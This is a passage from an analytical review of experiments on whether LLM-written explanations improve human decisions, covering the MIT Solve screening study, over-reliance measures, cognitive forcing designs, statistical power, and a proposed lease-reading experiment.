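Khanna and colleagues found a different pattern among their students, whose decisions they grouped by the accuracy and confidence of the first answers. When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations reduced results by 12.4 points for students who were competent but unsure and by 3.7 points for those who were less competent but confident. The net effect of explanations was a loss of 0.7 points for the first group and a gain of 9.9 for the second. These comparisons were exploratory, and the interaction between explanations and competence in the regression was not significant at the 5% level.

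This need not contradict the idea that experts judge explanations better. People who know more start with more correct answers, so wrong AI advice can lower their accuracy more and correct advice can raise it less. Two readers who are equally easy to persuade but differ in knowledge will therefore lose different amounts of accuracy. To compare their susceptibility, researchers need to count how often each adopts the AI's wrong answer, as Spitzer and colleagues did. Their results were broadly similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years' experience, so expertise beyond a certain level may make little difference.

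Khanna and colleagues' results suggest that showing explanations to everyone would do more good than showing them only to less competent physicians, at least when the AI is as much better than its users as it was in their study. They conclude the opposite, but their calculation applies the average gain among the less competent half, 4.7 points, to all decisions. Averaged over both halves, the gain from showing explanations only to this half is about 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 points from showing them to everyone.

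### Can readers check the reasons against the image?

If Fok and Weld are right, text should help most when readers can check the answer against the case in front of them. Radiologists have both the scan and the training to interpret it. Lay people can see the features of a mole that GPT-4V mentions but can't tell whether they indicate cancer. The medical students, who had only a written case, could confirm a blood-test result that GPT-4o cited but needed to know pharmacology to judge whether it had drawn the right conclusion.

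In all these studies, the ability to check an explanation depends on expertise, so comparing the studies cannot separate the effects of the two. Radiologists may also have had less to check against the scans than it seems. In the published example, GPT-4's reasoning mostly consists of findings repeated from the written description, such as masses in the liver, and what they suggest. A radiologist could assess that reasoning without examining the scan.

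The chest X-ray study offers a more direct test, because the same people read text with and without a heat map. When the AI was wrong, adding the heat map raised their accuracy by 7.3 points over text alone. The map shows where the AI found its evidence, which can make a written claim about the lung easier to check. It might also have made people more suspicious, since they thought poorly of the AI that gave only heat maps. Suspicion would have led them to reject right predictions as well, and when the AI was right but its explanations were poor, they were 5.7 points less accurate with the heat map than with text alone. But when the quality of the explanation matched that of the prediction, adding the heat map raised accuracy by 7.1 points across right and wrong predictions together. Suspicion alone would not produce that gain, so the heat map probably helped some readers judge what the text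 claimed.

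## A field experiment with innovation screeners

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for start-ups that tackle social problems. Its 2024 competition on access to health care drew 531 submissions. MIT Solve's staff usually screen out about half of all submissions before outside judges read the rest. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), 228 people screened 48 of the health submissions, with and without GPT-4's help, and made 3,002 decisions.

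Seventy-two of the screeners were experts, meaning MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates. The other 156 were community screeners: 113 business undergraduates, and 43 students and recent graduates from an international leadership programme. Each person worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no recommendation, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the submission on each criterion, or the same recommendations with written reasons. Everyone could open an AI-written summary of the submission, so even people who saw no recommendation had access to some AI help.

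### Objective and subjective criteria

MIT Solve rejects a submission that fails any one of five criteria. Its staff consider three of them objective: whether the product has reached the prototype stage, whether it addresses the competition's question, and whether it depends on technology. They consider the other two subjective, judged by opinion or instinct: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. The division isn't sharp, because anyone can see when an application is missing an answer, and people can disagree about whether a product addresses a broad question about health care.

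GPT-4 assessed each criterion separately, with one submission from the previous year that had passed and one that had failed as examples. It wrote out its reasoning, then gave a probability that the submission met the criterion. Lane and colleagues counted anything below 75% as a fail. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, and chose it so that GPT-4 would reject more than half of the submissions, as MIT Solve wanted. GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of the 48. Their regressions imply these pass rates:

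| GPT-4's recommendation | Submissions | Passed with no recommendation | Passed with recommendation alone | Passed with recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on an objective criterion | 11 | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 17 | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

When GPT-4 rejected a submission on a subjective criterion, adding its reasons to the recommendation lowered the pass rate by a further 11.5 percentage points (p = 0.006). For objective rejections, the reasons made no significant difference (p = 0.689). Across all submissions, people agreed with GPT-4 on 73% of decisions when they saw only its recommendation and on 75% when they also saw its reasons. People who saw no recommendation made the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time.

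This pattern fits Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability. A screener can check the application for signs of a prototype, but can't use it to settle whether the idea deserves a reviewer's time. However, the reasons could also increase acceptance more on subjective criteria, because people who saw only the recommendation already accepted 82% of the objective rejections but only 44% of the subjective ones.

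The 12-point difference comes from only 17 submissions, each with one set of reasons, so a few especially persuasive texts could account for much of it. The published margins of error are about as wide as they would be if the 1,018 decisions were unrelated. But each screener judged many submissions and many screeners judged each one, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The difference stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for the screener and the submission.

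GPT-4's reasons for subjective rejections swayed experts as well as community screeners, lowering their pass rates by 14 and 11 points respectively. Experts were less influenced when GPT-4 recommended a pass. Compared with no recommendation, a pass recommendation with reasons raised the pass rate by only 3 points among experts and by 16 among community screeners. But these experts knew MIT Solve's standards and weren't necessarily specialists in health care, so the result provides little evidence about whether a physician can judge a medical explanation.

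### Clicks and time

For 1,959 of the decisions, software counted the screener's clicks while they looked at the submission. Lane and colleagues treat clicks as a sign of engagement. They conclude that screeners who engaged more with GPT-4's objective rejections overrode them more often, especially when shown its reasons. For subjective rejections, they found that screeners who engaged more agreed with GPT-4 more often, particularly if they saw only the recommendation.

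The study's figures do not support its conclusion about overrides. The table shows the linear model's estimate of how much the pass rate differed between two groups of people when one clicked twice as much as the other.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject on an objective criterion | −27 points | −15 points | −8 points |
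| Reject on a subjective criterion | −7 points | −22 points | −16 points |

Every figure is negative, so people who clicked more were more likely to reject the submission, as GPT-4 recommended. For objective rejections, this tendency was significantly weaker with reasons than with no recommendation, but it did not reverse. Clicks may also be a poor measure of engagement, because anyone who rejected a submission had to select the criterion it failed, which could have added a click. Since people chose how much to click, the data cannot show that closer engagement changed their decisions.

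The time people took is better evidence of how they used the reasons. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each submission. GPT-4's reasons were about 200 words per criterion, so reading them for all five criteria at an average speed would have taken more than four minutes. But people took no longer with the reasons than without them. They must have skipped much of the text, or read it in time they would otherwise have spent on the submission.

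*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment with a prototype that recommends changes to nurses' shifts. When the advice came with an explanation, people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. They liked having explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were.

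### From an advantage to a paradox

Interpretations of the MIT Solve experiment have changed considerably since 2024. *The Future of Decision-Making*, an early summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, called narratives "particularly effective" because screeners were more likely to follow recommendations accompanied by them. That standard also counts a narrative as effective when it persuades people to accept a mistaken recommendation.

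An appendix to the 2024 article tests the quality of the screeners' decisions. Judges from MIT Solve rated the 48 submissions, with each judge scoring six. If screeners choose well, the submissions they pass should have higher ratings than the ones they reject. The table gives the difference in average rating between passed and rejected submissions.

| What the judges rated | No recommendation | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and reasons |
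|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the competition | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Screeners chose better with GPT-4's recommendations than without them. Lane and colleagues also say that people who saw only the recommendation outperformed those who also saw reasons, but the evidence for this is weak. The largest difference between the two groups, about 0.07, is only slightly bigger than its standard error, and the group that saw reasons did marginally better on feasibility.

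In 2025 the researchers retitled their work *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. The paradox is that organisations provide explanations to strengthen human judgement, but the explanations made people defer to the AI more. In this version, the researchers report that people screened better with either form of AI help than without it, but that adding reasons to the recommendation did not improve quality further. People agreed more with GPT-4 when its text was persuasive and its verdicts were consistent across criteria, which suggests that they took coherence as a sign of correctness. The researchers also found some evidence that narratives led people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

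The earlier version found narrative explanations no better than bare recommendations. The 2026 version is even more critical, finding that bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not, despite inducing higher compliance" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*).

The 2026 version uses the same screeners and submissions but a different standard for evaluating decisions. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a commentary by a consulting firm, four experts supplied the benchmark. Rejecting a submission the experts would have advanced counts as a false negative, and passing one they would have rejected counts as a false positive. This standard measures agreement with the experts' verdict, whereas the 2024 table compared average ratings, so the two may rank the conditions differently.

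Okoone reports that narratives reduced false positives but "substantially" increased false negatives. Wright attributes this to fewer "productive overrides", cases where a person rightly rejects the AI's advice. In Wright's account, people read the persuasive text instead of checking the submission themselves.

Judging by the 2024 pass rates, the reasons can have done only limited harm overall. They clearly changed the pass rate only for the 17 subjective rejections, where they produced 11.5 extra rejections per 100 decisions, or about four per 100 across all 48 submissions. Even if the experts would have advanced all 17, accuracy would have fallen by about four percentage points, unless the reasons also changed which of the other submissions people passed. A four-point drop could still mean a large proportional increase in false negatives.

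Whether the extra rejections were mistakes depends on how often GPT-4 was right to reject. The earlier formula for two options, d(2p − 1), applies within this group if the reasons raised agreement equally on right and wrong rejections. Here d is 11.5 points and p is the share of GPT-4's subjective rejections that the experts endorse. If p is 40%, accuracy in the group falls by 2.3 points, and if p is 60%, it rises by the same amount. With only 17 submissions, the result would change from one to the other if the experts changed their minds about three or four.

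Press reports make the effect sound more dramatic than this. Two thirds of the 228 screeners were students or recent graduates, though Wright and Okoone both describe the screeners as experienced. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, which reposts a Computerworld story, reports that the AI persuaded screeners to reject independent experts' decisions. But the researchers used the experts' verdicts to score the screeners' decisions afterwards, so the screeners weren't knowingly overruling anyone.

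### Why wrong rejections go unnoticed

Narratives made people more likely to follow GPT-4's subjective rejections but not its recommendations to pass. Okoone reports that the researchers link this to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. A rejection also doesn't commit anyone to spending money, and GPT-4's text gives the screener a ready justification for it. Other research on evaluation is consistent with this pattern. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) cites evidence that negative information from one reviewer disproportionately influences a group. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes a bias against novelty, in which people associate original ideas with impracticality even when they say they value creativity.

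Some of the asymmetry comes from how the researchers set up GPT-4. They instructed it to reject any submission that did not clearly meet the criterion, and it rejected 58% of submissions, while people without recommendations rejected 32%. Most of the disagreements were therefore about submissions that people were inclined to pass and GPT-4 rejected. A more lenient AI might have been just as effective at persuading people to pass weak ideas.

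Wrong rejections are harder to notice than wrong passes. An outside judge will read a weak submission that a screener passes and can turn it down, but nobody at MIT Solve sees a strong submission again after a screener rejects it. If the start-up later succeeds, the staff may never connect that success with their decision. *Innovating with Generative AI* calls such failures "by construction, invisible". Even a later success would not prove that the screener had made a mistake, because rejected work sometimes succeeds for reasons no panel could have foreseen.

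MIT Solve normally has two people screen each submission independently, and they meet only if they disagree. This protects an idea that one of them likes, but the protection weakens if both read the same argument against it. If two screeners judged a submission that GPT-4 had rejected on a subjective criterion, and each passed it at the average rate for their condition, both would reject it about 6% of the time with no recommendation, 19% with the recommendation alone and 31% with the recommendation and reasons. They would not meet to discuss those submissions because they had agreed.

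### What the field setting adds

The experiment used real submissions and MIT Solve's own criteria, and some of the screeners do this work as part of their jobs. The timer recreated some of the pressure that makes organisations want AI help. Participants judging invented cases at their own pace might read an explanation more carefully.

In other ways the experiment resembled a laboratory study. Most participants were not MIT Solve screeners, and they worked in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes for $15 to $20 or course credit. About 62 people judged each submission, so no one person's decision determined its outcome. The experiment also cannot show what happens after months of use, when staff might learn which of GPT-4's reasons to distrust.

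The experiment's main limitation is that nobody knows which submissions deserved to pass. Expert opinion is the only standard, and experts can share the screeners' blind spots, including any bias against novelty. A finding that narratives increased false negatives therefore means that they led screeners to reject more submissions that the experts passed. Only the start-ups' later history could show whether screeners rejected good ideas, and that history would depend partly on who received funding.

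The closest parallel is the nurse-scheduling tests, which used a prototype rather than software in daily use. They found no change in acceptance, so they do not confirm that explanations make workers more compliant.

### Explanations that serve other purposes

An organisation may need to explain its decisions even if doing so doesn't make them more accurate. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision as well as the AI's role in it, though the article probably wouldn't apply to a prize for start-ups.

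The article concerns what the affected person can learn after a decision is made. It does not require the decision-maker to read the AI's argument beforehand. A bank could show its staff only the recommendation and keep the reasons for applicants and auditors. It would also need to record why the employee agreed, since the employee may have rejected the applicant for different reasons than GPT-4 gave.

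For these purposes, faithfulness matters more than persuasiveness. According to Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reminded lenders in 2023 that they must give borrowers "specific" and "accurate" reasons when they use AI to refuse credit. An explanation that misstates why the model marked an applicant down would not meet that standard, even if the applicant found it convincing.

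Auditors can also use explanations to look for discrimination that decision-makers may prefer not to see. Infobae describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people acted as loan officers and reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to see why the AI rated one applicant riskier than another, even though the explanation might have shown that race or gender influenced the rating. They avoided explanations more often when their bonus depended on repayment. This suggests that someone with no stake in the loan should check the reasons.

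Explanations can also make a decision easier to accept. In UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 British adults imagined losing a court case that a judge had decided with AI help. On a seven-point scale, confidence in the reliability of the process averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when people learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they learned how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers present this as a gain in legitimacy, but a person who doesn't appeal a wrong ruling loses the main chance to correct it.

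## How to find out when narratives help

An organisation that has to record an AI's reasons can still choose when and how its staff see them. Researchers have tested several changes to the display, although the older tests mostly used highlights, scores or charts instead of LLM prose. Many reduced over-reliance, but few made people's decisions more accurate.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

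People who commit to an answer first have their own opinion to compare with the AI's reasons. In both of their dermatology experiments, Xu and colleagues had some participants diagnose each photograph before seeing the AI's help. The others had the help from the start, gave an answer, and then reconsidered it without the help.

Final accuracy was similar in the two orders, differing by 0.5 percentage points among lay people (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.6) and by −2.0 points among primary care physicians (−9.1 to 5.0). When the AI came first, the share of "deferential" participants, who got cases right only when the AI did, was 8.4 points higher among lay people (not significant) and 19.0 points higher among physicians who read LLM text. If the physicians were split evenly, each combination of order and display had only about 19 of them, so the 19.0-point difference is roughly four people.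 Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, which may be a sensible precaution but did not make the final diagnoses more accurate.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea along with two others in *To Trust or to Think*, a study of cognitive forcing, meaning designs that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's answer. They analysed responses from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were right about 75% of the time. The ordinary displays showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

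| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary display | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so people must have done worse on meals where the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. People also found the forcing designs more complex. Everyone with AI help saw an explanation, so the experiment does not show whether forcing makes an explanation more useful than a prediction alone.

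Forcing designs do not always reduce over-reliance either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk. They failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

### Making errors easier to see

In maze studies from 2022, Vasconcelos and colleagues presented the same AI explanation to one group as a path highlighted on the maze and to another as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). The highlighted path reduced over-reliance on the AI in the hardest mazes, but the written directions did no better than the prediction alone, presumably because people had to trace them step by step. In a small follow-up, 15 people saw a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none followed a wrong answer.

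The researchers made every wrong path cross a wall, so each explanation of a wrong answer contained a visible mistake, an advantage that LLM narratives lack.

Links to evidence are a more practical aid for LLM prose. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues varied whether an LLM's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong answers, so they helped people distinguish between the two. Readers can check the LLM's argument against a source.

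Breaking the AI's advice into parts worked less well in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026. Its 240 participants, who all had some experience with used cars, judged whether a car's asking price was reasonable. They saw an overall verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars. Half also saw separate verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based on the photographs and one based on the specifications.

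The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right equally often whether the two separate verdicts agreed or not. Agreement was therefore no evidence of accuracy, but people treated it as confirmation. When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised reliance on right predictions from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut error recovery from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Both verdicts came from the same LLM, which could easily make the same mistake twice.

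### Warnings and uncertainty

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three changes to GPT-4o's explanations with 400 people. Participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice. The LSAT advice was right half the time. One group saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another saw red and pink highlighting on words GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. A third read an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

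The table covers the LSAT cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Display | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanation | 66% | 56% | – |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | Similar |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | Longer |
| With answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | Longest |

Highlighting and implicit answers made people follow less of the wrong advice, but also seemed to make them follow less of the right advice. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. Committing to an answer is also weak protection against wrong advice. Everyone had done so, and people with the ordinary explanation still switched to more than half of the wrong advice (first row).

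The disclaimer looks best because it reduced over-reliance without reducing reliance on correct advice. Bo and colleagues divided the rate of reliance on correct advice by the rate of over-reliance, which gave 1.62 with the disclaimer and 1.17 without it (p = 0.04). But this is one of 36 comparisons in their results, everyone answered the same two LSAT questions, and the benefit did not appear in the bean task. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes.

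A warning that varies from case to case has more potential because it can help people see which answers to doubt. In the 2023 experiment by Marusich and colleagues, a small chart showed how likely the model's prediction was to be right. People who saw the chart were more accurate than people who saw the prediction alone (p = 0.049), and their confidence tracked their accuracy better. The reported test statistic implies a difference in accuracy of about 0.27 standard deviations, probably around two percentage points. People did not take significantly longer when they had the chart. In a second experiment with 600 people, four ways of drawing it worked about equally well.

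This is better than most results for explanations, but the researchers used the true answers to ensure that the uncertainty estimates were good. A bank cannot do that for a loan whose outcome is still unknown. The result shows what good estimates could do, but models don't always produce such estimates. On LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave high probabilities even when it was wrong.

An LLM could also explain its uncertainty in prose. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment that compared explanations of an AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty, and a numerical certainty score alone. Participants, who could also consult the underlying evidence, found the explanations helpful, particularly when the AI was right or very confident. Readers need help most when the AI is wrong, so a test of uncertainty explanations would have to show that they help in those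 cases.

### Reasons on request

If an explanation appears only on request, people spend no time reading it in the other cases. They can also ask about the point that puzzles them, which a fixed narrative may not address.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested interactive explanations with 306 people who judged loan applications before and after seeing an AI's advice. Some participants had a dashboard where they could choose among five kinds of explanation, such as SHAP values or the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. Others got the same information through a chat interface. Chat improved understanding and trust somewhat, but people over-relied on the AI with both interfaces, and more so when an LLM wrote the chat replies. The researchers suspect that exploring the explanations made people think they understood the AI better than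 they did.

Someone who already agrees with a wrong prediction also has little reason to click for an explanation, even though that person most needs a warning. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. It also cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason about an LLM's answer can help them notice flawed claims.

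A test of on-demand explanations should compare everyone who had the button with everyone who did not. Comparing people who clicked it with people who did not would be misleading, because those who click may already be more careful or less sure of the answer.

### Why many null results are weak

Many of the experiments on narratives found no significant difference in accuracy. How informative these results are depends on statistical power, the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power.

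The 2026 experiment by Marusich and colleagues had 80 people per group and 20 decisions per person. If people are right about 70% of the time, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / (20 × 80)) = 0.0162, or 1.62 percentage points

For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

smallest difference detectable = 2.8 × 1.62 = 4.5 points

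The same formula gives the number of people needed for a smaller effect. Detecting the 2.4-point gain from the earlier example, in which reliance rose by six points on every prediction, would take

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 2.8² / (20 × 0.024²) ≈ 286 people per group

| True difference in accuracy | People needed per group | Chance of detecting it with 80 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 17 | Over 99% |
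| 5 points | 66 | 87% |
| 3 points | 183 | 46% |
| 2.4 points | 286 | 32% |
| 1 point | 1,646 | 9% |

These estimates assume that scores vary only by luck, with everyone having the same 70% chance of getting each answer right. If people also differ in skill by a standard deviation of five points, detecting a 2.4-point difference takes about 354 people per group. Correcting for comparisons between several groups raises that number further. Combining the three narrative groups into one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 4.5 to about 3.7 points.

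The used-car experiment suggests that the assumption about luck is reasonable. Its participants made 16 decisions each and chose correctly about 64% of the time, so luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, close to the actual 11.5.

Smaller experiments can miss much larger effects. The visual-puzzle study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* had 20 people per group, who each did ten puzzles. By the same calculation, it could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. It found no significant benefit from LLM explanations, but it could have missed a large one.

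The used-car experiment also compared people who read GPT-5.1's explanations with people who did not. Explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test). Reliance on right predictions rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, while error recovery fell slightly, from 40.0% to 37.7%. Explanations did not significantly improve discernment, so the gain seems to come mostly from people agreeing more with an AI that was usually right.

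This is one of the best recent tests of LLM narratives, since the researchers preregistered it and held the AI's accuracy constant. But they calculated that the experiment could reliably detect only gains of 3.7 points or more. In an experiment with low power, an effect usually reaches significance only if chance has made it look larger than it is, so the true gain may be below 2.9 points.

Discernment is harder to measure than accuracy because it depends on the few cases where the AI is wrong. Suppose each person sees 14 right and 6 wrong predictions and follows 80% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. With 80 people per group, the smallest detectable change in discernment is about 10 points, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a serious loss.

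### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A non-significant result can hide an effect that matters, so researchers who want to show that an effect is negligible need an equivalence test.

To test whether a narrative's effect is negligible, researchers first choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a benefit larger than the margin and one to rule out a harm larger than it. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

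Suppose a difference of less than two points in either direction is too small to matter. With 80 people per group and 20 decisions each, the 90% interval extends about 2.7 points on each side of the estimate, so it could not fit between −2 and +2 even if both groups had the same score. An experiment would need about 450 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero. With a three-point margin, it would need about 200.

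In the dermatology study, neither order of advice produced a significant advantage, but this null result is strong for lay people and weak for physicians. The interval for lay people, −1.7 to 2.6, would fit within a three-point margin, which is good evidence that order had little effect on their accuracy. A real equivalence test, however, would set the margin in advance. The physicians' interval, −9.1 to 5.0, is compatible with either a large harm or a useful benefit, so only the lay result is much use to a hospital or app designer.

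Vasconcelos and colleagues came close to making this mistake in their maze studies. They predicted that explanations would not affect over-reliance on easy mazes, and counted the prediction as confirmed because the estimated difference was near zero. But the 95% interval ran from −1.7 to 2.2 on their model's scale, so the data could not rule out an effect as large as the 1.7 they found on hard mazes.

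The smallest gain in accuracy that justifies a narrative depends on how long it takes to read and how much a mistake matters. If reading it adds 30 seconds to each decision, 100 decisions take 50 minutes longer. A gain of two percentage points would prevent two mistakes in those 100 decisions, or one for every 25 minutes of extra reading. That would be worthwhile for diagnosing cancer but not for sorting routine emails.

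### Do long experiments cause over-reliance?

Participants in these experiments often judge 20 to 50 similar cases in a row. They may get bored, stop checking and accept whatever the AI recommends. If so, people who consult an AI only occasionally over-rely on it less than these participants do.

In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this objection. Their participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's profession with the help of an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. Half of each group saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. Every set of five contained one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track over-reliance throughout the task.

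In the single session, over-reliance rose by an estimated 13 points from the first set to the last, while the time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Both changes would be consistent with boredom, but people might also have sped up because they had learned the task, or followed the AI more because they had come to trust it.

Splitting the work into short sessions should have separated boredom from the other explanations, but the results did not settle whether boredom was the cause. Over-reliance also rose across the short sessions among people who saw highlights, though it fell slightly among people who did not. Averaged over all 50 biographies, neither the sessions nor the highlights made a significant difference. Only 47 people provided usable data, about 12 for each combination of session format and highlights, and some complained about having so many sessions.

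Even if participants get bored, their boredom does not explain away a difference between randomly formed groups that judge equally many cases, but it does affect how far that difference generalises. Bored participants may stop reading a narrative, which would hide its effect, or read the narrative and skip the record, which would exaggerate it. Researchers can check for this by reporting results for early and late cases separately. They should be careful about giving each person more cases to gain statistical power.

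Other features of an experiment affect reliance too. Bo and colleagues had participants answer before seeing the advice because they thought people who see it immediately engage less and rely on it too much. They also note that people who know they are in an experiment may be unusually cautious.

### A decisive experiment

A better experiment would need a task in which researchers can vary only whether readers can check the reasons. Questions about contracts would work. For example, a participant might read a two-page lease and decide whether it allows the tenant to sublet without permission. The researchers would write each lease so that its text settled the answer.

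Everyone would first read the lease. In the checkable version, it would stay on the screen when the AI's answer appeared. In the other version, it would disappear, so readers could check the AI's reasons only against their memory of it. The question, prediction and narrative would be the same in both versions.

Each version would have four randomly formed groups:

| Group | What people see | Purpose |
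|---|---|---|
| Human only | The lease | Shows how accurate people are without AI |
| Prediction alone | The lease and the AI's answer | Provides the baseline for the effect of text |
| Placebo | The same answer with uninformative text | Shows the effect of having any explanation |
| Real narrative | The same answer with reasons from the lease | Shows what the content adds |

The placebo should match the real narrative in length and tone but contain no information about the lease or the AI's general accuracy. For example, it might say that the system compared the relevant terms and reached the answer they supported. A narrative from another lease would be a poor placebo because readers would notice the wrong names and clauses.

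The researchers would vary the AI's accuracy separately, by choosing cases so that it was right on 12 of 20 for some participants and on 16 of 20 for others. The two sets of cases should be equally hard for people working without AI. If narratives only make people agree with the AI more often, by the same amount on every prediction, they should raise participants' accuracy three times as much when the AI is 80% accurate as when it is 60% accurate. Participants would get no feedback, so they would have to judge each prediction from the lease and the text.

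The researchers would preregister discernment as the main outcome and also report accuracy, over-reliance and time. They should measure time from when the lease first appears to the final answer, and show the whole narrative at once. They should also avoid rules such as the 20-second minimum in the used-car experiment, which can hide differences in time.

With 450 people in each AI group and 150 in each human-only group, the experiment would need 3,000 participants. By the same kind of estimate as before, it could detect a change of about two points in accuracy and 4.5 points in discernment, and could show that accuracy is equivalent to within two points. It could also detect a difference of about 6.5 points between the effects on discernment in the checkable and uncheckable versions. Paying each participant $5, as Marusich and colleagues did in 2026, would cost $15,000.

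The experiment would also need several hundred leases. In the used-car experiment, accuracy varied substantially between cars, but differences between participants were hardly larger than chance would produce. Participants saw cases from a pool of 64 cars, and the AI was wrong on only 16 of them. Adding more participants would have done little to show whether explanations for other cars would have the same effect.

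Having lawyers judge the same leases would separate expertise from the difficulty of the task. Recruiting thousands of lawyers is unrealistic, but 100 could see the prediction alone and another 100 could also read the narrative. If the AI were right on 12 of 20 cases, the experiment could detect only changes in discernment of about eight points or more. It could therefore find a large protective effect of expertise, but not a small one.

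The experiment should use the most capable LLM available when it starts. Marusich and colleagues published their results 14 months after generating their narratives, but the used-car researchers collected their listings in June 2026 and published in November, so such a long delay is avoidable. If a newer LLM makes few mistakes, researchers will have to run it on many more leases to find enough wrong answers.

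### Results that would favour or count against narratives

The possible results would have different practical implications.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Real narratives improve discernment more than the placebo and the prediction alone, and raise accuracy by more than two points | Readers use the reasons to judge the answer, which favours narratives |
| Accuracy rises, mostly with the more accurate AI, but discernment does not | Narratives make people agree more, which helps only while the AI is good enough |
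| The placebo and the real narrative have equivalent effects | The content of the reasons does not matter |
| Accuracy is equivalent to that with the prediction alone, and decisions take longer | Narratives cost time and bring no useful gain in accuracy |
| Discernment falls | Narratives make errors harder to notice, which counts against them even if accuracy rises |

The last result would be especially worrying where a few mistakes are very harmful, because a narrative could raise average accuracy while hiding those mistakes.

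If Fok and Weld are right about verifiability, real narratives should improve discernment when the lease stays on the screen and do little when it disappears. An equal improvement in both versions would be evidence against their account and suggest that readers can recognise bad reasons without checking them. If narratives did not help even with the lease in view, people most likely did not check them against it. Response times would help test this, since someone who answers a few seconds after the narrative appears cannot have compared it with a two-page lease.

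Two more groups would be worth adding if the budget allowed. One would get the narrative only on request. The other would read a text that assessed both possible answers, as ChatGPT-5's successful LSAT explanations assessed every option. If that text improved discernment and the ordinary narrative did not, designers should ask LLMs to compare the alternatives instead of justifying their answers.
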